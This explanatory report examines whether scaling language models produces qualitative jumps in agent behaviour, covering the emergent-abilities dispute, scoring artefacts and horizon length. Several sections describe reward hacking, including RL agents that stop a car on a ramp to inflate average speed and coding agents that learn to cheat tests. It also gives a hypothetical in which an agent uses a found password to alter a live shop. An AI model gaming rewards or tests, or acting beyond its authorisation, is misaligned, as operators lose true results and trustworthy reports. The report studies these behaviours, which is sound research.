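# Does scaling up language models change how agents behave? The evidence for capability jumps

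## What counts as scale and as a qualitative change in an agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers have made these models much larger since the late 2010s. Prediction improves so regularly with size that researchers fit curves to the improvement, called scaling laws. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that these curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

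Developers have recently begun to run language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results with little human input. An agent might repair a program, book a trip or search a company's network for weaknesses. Researchers disagree about whether an agent with a larger model does the same things with fewer mistakes or, at some size, begins to do things that no smaller model did. The difference matters to people who test agents for safety, because they can test only today's models. They can extrapolate to next year's agents if behaviour changes gradually, but they may have nothing to extrapolate from if it jumps.

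### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that an agent repeats: it plans how to make progress on the task, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome. By this definition, a system without that loop, such as a chatbot that answers one question and stops, is not an agent. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools and tracks the state of the task. Reid and colleagues use "harness" more narrowly, for the code that runs the loop, and call the added tools and memory the "scaffold". Because the two words overlap in practice, this report uses "scaffold" for all the software around the model.

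Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the code of an online shop, where one automated test fails because a discount is calculated wrongly. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools: a file reader, an editor and a command line. The model outputs a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs it and adds the error message to the model's next input. The model then outputs a request for the file that computes discounts, then an edit to that file, then the test command again. If the test still fails, the cycle repeats. The model retains nothing between calls, so its memory is the record of earlier steps, which the scaffold sends back each time, or a summary once the record is too long to fit in the input.

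The model only produces text (or other output such as image coordinates), and it affects the world only through the scaffold. An agent's behaviour can therefore change even if the model stays the same. For example, the repair agent may look up the error message if it gets a web browser, or finish jobs it used to abandon halfway if it gets a file for notes. Researchers have to rule out such changes to the scaffold before they can claim that a larger model made an agent behave differently.

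### Kinds of scale

Parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust them. The two usually rise together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the company's earlier Gopher, but Wei and colleagues put the training compute of both at about 5 × 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues use "scale" to mean parameters and training compute, and the word has that meaning here unless qualified.

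Two other quantities matter at least as much for agents. The first is the amount of reinforcement learning, which developers often add after a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reid and colleagues credit this method with much of the skill of the agents now in use. It works best where a program can verify the result, as in software engineering, and less well in law or long-range planning, where nobody can check an answer quickly. A developer can spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning without changing the number of parameters.

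Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. A model that writes two pages of reasoning before each command uses more of it than one that issues the command immediately, and so does an agent whose scaffold allows two hundred rounds of the loop instead of twenty. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) treats models that combine reinforcement learning with search when answering as a separate class, "large reasoning models". The same weights can produce quite different behaviour with different amounts of test-time compute. A fair comparison between a small and a large model therefore has to fix the number of steps and the length of the reasoning, and even then the large model uses more computation per token.

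### Model families and release series

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains by one recipe, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, which has versions from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If a researcher runs each model in a family in the same scaffold on the same tasks, there are few explanations besides size for a difference in behaviour. But in most families the developer also uses more compute to train the larger models, so the comparison usually measures the combined effect of parameters and training compute.

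Most public discussion of agents is based on comparing a developer's successive flagship models. Between releases, the developer changes the training data, the reinforcement learning and often the scaffold. Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish parameter counts or training compute, so an outsider may be unable to tell which of two releases is larger.

Older models with published sizes show that a release series can mislead about the effect of size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored near chance. A version of Google's later PaLM scored above chance on all of them with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suspect that better data and some architectural changes explain the difference, but testing each one separately would have been too expensive. *Understanding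 Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar case, in which Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Anyone who assumed the newer models were larger would have credited size with gains that came from elsewhere. A release series is good evidence of what agents can now do and how fast that is changing, but it can't show by itself how much each cause contributed.

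### Four things "qualitative change" can mean

Wei and colleagues take their general idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson: quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. Applied to agents, this idea covers at least four different claims.

A threshold ability is nearly absent in smaller models and clearly present in larger ones. To show one, a researcher needs a model family with several sizes on both sides of the supposed threshold, and enough test questions to tell a score of zero from a score of one in a thousand. The change should also appear on a measure that gives partial credit because, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed, all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden.

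A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a measured trend that the earlier data did not predict. A series of model releases is enough to test for one, provided that the measure stays the same throughout. The researcher fits a line to the points before the supposed break, extends it, and checks whether several later points stay off it. One record score is not enough, because later models may return to the line. Even a genuine break does not show its cause, which could be larger models, more reinforcement learning or a better scaffold.

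A strategy change is a switch to a different way of pursuing the same objective, and it may not affect scores at all. One agent might repair the shop's discount by altering lines until the test passes. Another might write a small program that reproduces the fault, trace it to its source and make a single edit. Both succeed, so they would get the same score. To detect the difference, researchers have to fix categories in advance and have records of what the agents did sorted into them, preferably by people who do not know which model produced which record. They also have to keep the task and the tools the same, because a new tool can lead to a new strategy.

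A qualitative change can also be a new kind of unauthorised action, meaning one outside what an agent's instructions or operators permitted. For example, the repair agent might find a password in a configuration file and use it to change prices in the live shop. To call this a new kind of behaviour, one needs a clear statement of what the operators allowed, a full log, and runs in which smaller models had the same access and opportunity. Without those runs, a first incident may only mean that nobody had given earlier agents a way to reach the live shop. How much an agent is used also matters, because an action that occurs once in ten thousand runs will probably turn up first in whichever agent people use most.

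### The claim of emergent abilities

The most developed argument about qualitative change concerns threshold abilities. It was first made about models that answer single questions, before agents were common. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Plotted against scale, performance stays close to chance up to some critical point and then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

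One of their curves comes from an arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a crow­d-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks. Models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). For LaMDA, the rise comes at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). In Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, the GPT-3 curve for multi-digit addition is instead flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and jumps after that.

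Berti and colleagues quote figures for three-digit addition from Ganguli and colleagues that help explain both accounts. Accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes, so the steepest part of the curve is a line between just two models, one more than thirteen times as large as the other.

Agents depend on some of the other abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. Prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results only at around 100 billion parameters. Further training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and helped only at about 100 billion. But other researchers soon got similar instruction-following from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not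 fixed.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offer another explanation of such curves. Suppose a model's chance of getting one token right, p, rises smoothly as the model grows. In their illustration, the prediction error per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c positive and α negative. If an answer has L tokens and earns a point only when all of them are right, the chance of a point is p^L, assuming errors are independent. If the score instead counts wrong tokens, it falls roughly in proportion to the error rate, as L(1 − p).

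With ten tokens the two scores look like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.70 has made real progress, but its all-or-nothing score barely changes. Between 0.90 and 0.99, the same score rises from 35% to 90%. Small tests make the effect worse. A model whose true score is 0.1% will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and a researcher would then report that the ability is absent.

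If we treat each sum in Ganguli and colleagues' addition figures as four independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% accuracy per digit. The last rise is the largest, but it covers a thirteenfold increase in model size, while the earlier one covers only a doubling. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy per digit rises no faster after 13 billion parameters than before. The calculation is crude, because carrying makes the digits in a sum depend on one another and GPT-3 does not read numbers digit by digit. Still, it shows that little of the apparent jump has to come from a change in the model.

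Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. As the models got larger, performance on the longer answers jumped when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when scored by the number of token edits needed to reach the right answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact matching.

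Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One is exact matching, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Under the second rule, a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 on a question with two options turns a zero into a one. Wei and colleagues had argued that scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which have no long answer to get right. The second rule partly answers that objection, since it can produce a jump in those tasks too. For LaMDA, whose outputs are public, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Berti and colleagues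 count only three tasks in that demonstration, one of which had shown no jump under the original rule.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced "emergence" in small image networks. The networks' error fell steadily with size, but when the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff, the share of images reconstructed rose sharply.

Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They say that some claimed emergent abilities are probably mirages, but state that they are not claiming language models cannot have real ones. They also discuss a rival account by Caballero and colleagues, in which the underlying power law has breaks, and allow that both accounts could be true of different abilities. They admit that the independence assumption is false, but use it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

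### Tasks that need every part right

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the arithmetic but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He compares a model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump rises steadily, while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle quickly goes from almost nothing to almost certain. If the task is to clear hurdles, the sharp curve is the one that matters. Many real tasks are like this, especially those that need a chain of reasoning, because one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. Barak adds that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before somebody has solved it, so they might be unable to say which new tasks a model will solve even if they could forecast its prediction error exactly.

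His point applies more strongly to agents than to the question-answering models of 2022. The owner of the online shop gains nothing from a repair that is right in five places out of six, and some evaluators now use an even longer task, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Solving the same formula for the number of steps gives a model's horizon length, which is the number of steps it can carry out in a row at a chosen success rate.

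Unlike a model giving a ten-token answer, an agent sees the results of its actions, so it can notice a failed test and go back. The formula p^L leaves out this ability to recover. If larger models recover from errors more often, long tasks will become feasible sooner than the formula implies. But an agent that builds on its own undetected mistake will do worse than the formula predicts. The number of steps alone therefore does not determine how sharply an agent's performance rises with scale.

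Barak's reply shows that jumps still matter in practice. But it gives no reason to think that the model reorganises internally when the score rises sharply, and a developer who can measure success at each step of a task might be able to predict the jump.

### Thresholds that survive a graded score

In another reply, Du and colleagues looked for thresholds that remain when models receive partial credit. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters with the same architecture on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the model's average prediction error on its training text, instead of size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two examinations and two sets of mathematical word problems, all three models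 stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve.

To address the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues rescored the two examinations with two graded measures, the probability the model gives to the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point remained. The Brier score improved somewhat before it, but only to the value a model would get by giving every option the same probability. They did not repeat this check for the mathematics problems.

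In Du and colleagues' curves, performance stays flat until loss falls to 2.2, then climbs gradually. This supports the claim that one cannot foresee an ability by extending the flat part of a curve, but gives little support to the claim that abilities arrive suddenly. Models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size, so a small model that trains for long enough can pass the same threshold as a large one. The figure of 2.2 does not transfer to other models, because the loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

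A more clear-cut threshold comes from a constructed task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage thesis, and it is one insofar as it proves that such thresholds can exist. It does not establish how often real tasks have them. An agent may also be able to partly get around the layer minimum, since each pass through its loop runs the model's layers again on its earlier output.

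### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the mirage paper did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. Berti and colleagues, whose survey includes work up to 2026, side against the paper. They object that counting token edits is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one edit away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000. This is a fair objection about what the score means to a user, but it doesn't show whether the model's underlying accuracy rises smoothly.

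They also point to tasks on which performance jumped even under scores that give partial credit, such as translation from French to English. The translation example is weaker evidence than it seems because it was scored with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show by simulation that BLEU itself turns small changes in error rate into large changes in score.

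*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models of each size, varying only the seed, a number that determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. It then tested whether the models could handle longer sums than those in their training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. Depending on which seeds were chosen, the same experiment could show either sudden or smooth improvement as models grew.

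Berti and colleagues, who attribute this argument to Zhao and colleagues, report that the two clusters persist under a continuous measure of error and that the share of successful runs rises smoothly with size. On this account, each model either has the skill or lacks it, but the probability of acquiring it rises gradually with size. A developer who trains one flagship model at each size sees only one outcome per size, so a jump between two releases could be partly luck, at least for skills close to their threshold.

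The rest of the recent evidence is mixed. Sun and Wang, again in Berti and colleagues' account, analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is a useful check on conclusions from a few famous models, but the leaderboard mixes many training recipes. If each recipe has its threshold at a different model size, the average will rise gradually even if every individual curve jumps. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found that, below a critical model size or a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the biographies. That transition appeared in the prediction error itself, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule cannot have produced it.

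Few of these researchers would now treat a sudden jump in a benchmark score as sufficient evidence of a qualitative change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that an S-shaped curve need not reflect an abrupt change inside the model, calls for continuous internal measures, and reports discontinuities in those measures. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell ask for an identified internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour, a standard Berti and colleagues adopt. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's original list have not been tested against it. Such work requires access to a model's weights, but for the closed models behind the most capable agents, outside researchers have only scores and records of the agents' actions.

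## Reinforcement-learning agents that change strategy as their networks grow

Researchers can avoid the secrecy around frontier models by training small agents from scratch, changing only the size of the network, and comparing how the agents behave. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the clearest early experiment on agent size and behaviour. Each agent was a small neural network, not a language model, and was trained only by reinforcement learning. The network, called a policy, took in a description of a simulated world and output an action, such as how hard a car should accelerate.

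### Proxy reward and true reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on a numerical reward that someone has to write down. This formula, called the proxy reward, usually only approximates the true reward, which measures what the designer wants.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe how sensible designers end up with bad proxies. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a quantity that tracks the goal under those conditions. In a traffic simulator that Pan and colleagues had also used, the goal is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. While the simulated cars drive roughly as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When an agent is trained to raise the average speed, this correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than under human-like driving. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a proxy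 correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars on a road, setting a government's COVID restrictions, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks. Some gave part of the goal too little weight, for example by hardly penalising lane changes. Others measured a different quantity, such as speed instead of commuting time. For each proxy, they trained networks whose parameter counts spanned two to four orders of magnitude, and scored the policies on both the proxy and the true reward.

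Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell as the network grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply, and the agent had switched to a visibly different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions, after abrupt changes in matter such as freezing.

Their best-known case is a highway merge. The policy controls a car on a ramp, while a model of human driving controls the more numerous cars on the highway. Small policies let the car merge, which briefly slows the traffic behind it. Large policies keep the car stopped on the ramp, so the highway traffic flows freely and the average speed goes up.

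Suppose, as an invented example, that 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 average 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 27 and the average over all 20 is 25.65, so the proxy improves. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes, the average time to cover a kilometre rises from 40 seconds to 67.

The other five cases limit how much of the harm can be attributed to network size. In the insulin task, where the proxy counted health risk but ignored the cost of treatment, true reward declined as networks grew, but without a sudden switch. In the remaining four, including both Riverraid proxies, larger networks did no worse on the true reward. Larger networks lowered true reward only where the proxy favored a bad strategy and the network could carry it out.

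Pan and colleagues also varied three other things that make an agent more capable. Longer training in Riverraid raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, wider random testing gave the agent more accurate information about infections, which tended to lower the true reward and had no clear effect on the proxy reward. Adding parameters is therefore only one way to cause the problem, and someone who tracked only parameter counts could miss it.

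### Smooth scaling laws for the same kind of agent

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) found in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that reinforcement-learning agents improve very smoothly as their networks grow. They trained agents on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a task of labelling handwritten digits. When they varied network width in the video games and the digit task, the largest networks had 512 times as many parameters as the smallest.

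The usual score, the average reward per episode, did not rise smoothly. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent gets one point per enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least training compute with which a model of any size in the family reaches the same score. On this measure, I, their results fit a power law in the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the game E:

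I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

The other symbols are positive constants that differ between tasks. If the agent has unlimited practice, only the network's size limits its performance, and if the network's size is unlimited, only the amount of practice does.

Part of this smoothness comes from how intrinsic performance is defined. For the best model size at each compute budget, it equals training compute, so it has to rise in a straight line. But Hilton and colleagues found that the learning curves of all the other sizes also fit the same equation, excluding the earliest part of training. They also found two measures that behave almost as regularly without being defined through compute: the ratio of failures to successes in the game CoinRun, and a skill rating in Dota 2 based on who beats whom.

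*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extended the rating idea to single-player games. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and whichever scores higher on a level wins it. The researchers compute an Elo rating from these wins, as in chess. In Craftax, a survival game with dungeons, the rating rose by about 224 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, which means an agent trained with ten times the compute of its opponent wins about 78% of levels. They fitted this law on budgets up to 10¹⁷ operations, and its predictions of win rate were off by about 6 percentage points at 10¹⁸ and 11 at 10¹⁹. The same method failed badly in Craftax when applied to the average score.

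These results do not contradict the highway-merge result. Hilton and colleagues measured agents' performance on the reward they were trained on, whereas Pan and colleagues found the sharp falls in a different reward, which the agents never saw. Intrinsic performance also depends only on the score, not on the strategy that earned it, so a smooth curve can't rule out a strategy change.

### How gradual competence can produce an abrupt change

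If blocking the ramp in the invented merge takes skill, a clumsy policy that tries it sometimes lets the car creep out, so everyone brakes and the average speed drops to 22. Merging is easy and always gives 25. The table shows what happens if control improves gradually and the agent always uses the strategy that earns more proxy reward.

| How often the car stays put when the policy tries to block | Average speed from blocking | Strategy chosen | Average speed obtained | Average time per kilometre |
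|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24.6 | Merge | 25.0 | 40 seconds |
| 80% | 24.9 | Merge | 25.0 | 40 seconds |
| 85% | 25.1 | Block | 25.1 | 64 seconds |
| 90% | 25.3 | Block | 25.3 | 65 seconds |
| 100% | 25.7 | Block | 25.7 | 67 seconds |

Between the second and third rows, control improves by five percentage points and the proxy reward by less than half a percent, but the average journey becomes 60% longer. Both strategies earn the same proxy reward at the exact point where the agent switches between them, so only the true reward, which may differ between the strategies, can jump there.

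A researcher who knew about blocking could have tested how well smaller policies do it and predicted the switch. But it is hard to think of the strategy beforehand. Barak raised much the same problem about tasks nobody has yet solved.

The table simplifies how training works. In practice, an agent adjusts what it already does instead of comparing complete strategies and picking the best. It may go on merging long after blocking would bring more reward, because it has never tried to block properly. The network size at which it switches therefore depends partly on luck. Pan and colleagues did not measure control separately from network size, so this account is a plausible explanation of their result, but they did not demonstrate it. It does fit their finding about finer acceleration control, in which the agent gained precision without a larger network.

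*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how training on a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. All achievable policies then form a solid with flat faces, and the expected reward is a linear function on it, so at least one best policy lies at a corner. Training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then turns and continues along the face. If the proxy points less than 90 degrees away from the true reward and training starts inside the solid, the true reward rises until the first turn, after which it may fall. A small change in the proxy can also move the best policy to a different corner.

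Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial worlds with randomly drawn rewards, using no neural networks. As they optimised the proxy reward more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This result applies to network size only to the extent that larger networks get closer to the highest possible proxy reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that is good enough at maximising a fixed, flawed measure of outcomes will produce a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. The paper acknowledges that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. Its theorem assumes an agent that maximises the flawed measure exactly, so it gives little help in finding the size at which a real agent's behaviour would change.

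### Strategy changes without a flawed reward

An agent can also change strategy when its reward is specified correctly. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that agents first learned to fight enemies, which is easier than reaching the dungeon entrance. With about 10¹⁴ operations of training, agents of every size rarely entered the dungeon. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they entered it and avoided fights, although fighting still earned reward. More training brought about this switch, and the larger of two networks performed better before it, worse just after it, and better again at 10¹⁵ operations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another doesn't require extra capacity, so the agent benefits more from the extra practice that a smaller network gets for the same compute.

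This experiment comes closest to showing both a strategy change and a smooth scaling law. But the scaling law for Elo ratings starts at 10¹⁵ operations, after the switch, so it doesn't show that ratings rose smoothly while the strategy changed.

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about size. The researchers gave simulated robots a goal position, without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward for how to move, and increased the number of layers in their networks from 4 to as many as 1,024. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for a four-legged robot in a large maze. A humanoid robot fell or threw itself towards its goal with a 4-layer network, but walked upright with 16 layers. When a wall stood in the way, a 64-layer agent collapsed, but a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it.

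Wang and colleagues also tested why depth helped. They had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from the same data. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A slightly better agent therefore reaches new situations, learns from them and becomes better still. This feedback can also turn a modest difference in ability into a large difference in behaviour, even when the proxy and true reward don't conflict.

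The jumps are limited evidence of a threshold. The score counts the time steps a robot spends near its goal, so partial progress scores nothing, and the main comparison doubled the depth each time. The falling, walking and vaulting don't depend on the scoring rule, but Wang and colleagues identified them by looking at the agents afterwards, without categories fixed in advance. Extra depth also didn't help with several standard learning algorithms, and it helped little when agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data. On three tasks, an 8-layer network beat much wider 4-layer networks, so where the parameters are added matters more here than how many there are.

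### What carries over to language-model agents

Pan and colleagues tested only a few network sizes per task, so they could not tell a sudden switch from a steep but continuous change between neighbouring sizes. They also built the proxies by hand to study how rewards go wrong, so the five falls in nine cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary reward would fail.

The larger difference is in training. Each of their agents started with no knowledge and trained directly on the flawed reward until it had found what earned it. A language model first learns from text, and people who later give it a task usually don't train it on that task. The comparison is closer when developers train coding agents on automatic tests, which the agents sometimes learn to cheat.

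Karwowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which language models trained against a learned proxy also improved and then got worse on the reward that the proxy was meant to imitate. The decline was gentler when the proxy network was larger or had more training data, so scale can also reduce the problem if developers scale up the proxy as well as the agent.

Developers of language models also commonly penalise a model during this training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues found that similar penalties reduced reward hacking in the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks, and worked better when they compared the situations an agent reaches as well as its individual actions. Comparing situations helps with a car parked on a ramp, for example, because each moment of braking looks ordinary but human drivers almost never sit there for ten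 minutes.

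## How many steps larger models can carry out without error

An agent with a sound strategy can still fail by making a mistake in one step. The repair agent from the online-shop example might know which forty edits to make and get the thirty-first wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. Because they measured execution alone, in two model families, their experiment is one of the better tests of how model size affects performance on long tasks.

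Sinha and colleagues were also responding to a dispute about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had found that even models trained to reason fail once a task gets long enough, and concluded that the models give only an illusion of thinking. Sinha and colleagues point out that those models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they may have known what to do but made a mistake carrying it out.

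### From accuracy per step to horizon length

As with answers scored all-or-nothing, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
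|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 90% |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly ln(2)/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A rise in p from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it adds 69 steps to the horizon. The paper's title refers to an "illusion" because returns that seem to shrink on short tasks can continue on long ones. The formula doesn't show how hard it is to halve the error rate again.

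An agent's success at a job of fixed length can rise steeply with model size even when the number of steps it can carry out grows smoothly. If accuracy per step rises with the number of parameters N as in Schaeffer and colleagues' illustration, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error) is ln(2) × (N/c)^(−α), with c positive and α negative, which is a power law with no threshold.

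The derivation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself.

### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and outputs the new total. If "river" stands for 40 and "table" for −15, and the model receives them in that order, the right answers are 40 and then 25. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

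Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, using 100 samples for each. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. The researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

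The larger models' advantage can't come from greater knowledge, because the prompt contains all the information they need. When the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, models did each almost perfectly over many turns. When the models received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models seem to have difficulty keeping track of one thing while doing another.

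Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this effect by sampling several answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn and taking the most common one. This helped only a little, so majority voting with a smaller model can't provide much of the benefit of a larger one.

Some of the errors had little to do with arithmetic. Around a tenth of samples broke the required answer format, and Qwen3-8B did worse because it often wrote the whole calculation inside its answer. Sinha and colleagues counted these as failures, and one failure ends the run, so the exact horizons partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

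### Errors that lead to more errors

The constant-accuracy assumption fails on this task. If half the runs contain a mistake by turn 15, average accuracy per turn is at most about 95.5%. A model that stayed at 99% would have reached turn 69 before half its runs contained a mistake. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy on individual turns and found that it fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy may decline over many turns because the input grows with every turn, and models handle long inputs less well. It may also decline because a model's earlier mistakes remain in its input and make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, they replaced a model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every past answer is correct, only length can cause a decline.

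The measure scores only the update to the total, so a wrong starting total does not count against the model. If the history shows 57 when the true total is 50, and the next word is worth −12, an answer of 45 counts as correct.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 improved steadily with model size. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were almost perfect. But all the models, including these three, became less accurate as the researchers inserted more wrong answers into the history. Greater size therefore largely prevented accuracy from falling with length, at least up to 100 turns, but did not prevent self-conditioning.

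Sinha and colleagues propose that because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, they tend to follow a record full of wrong sums with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their input, so there is no obvious reason why size should help. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

To see whether self-conditioning matters outside a synthetic task, Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). These figures are rough, because an agent that repeats a bad search may be copying its own history or may be unable to generate a better search.

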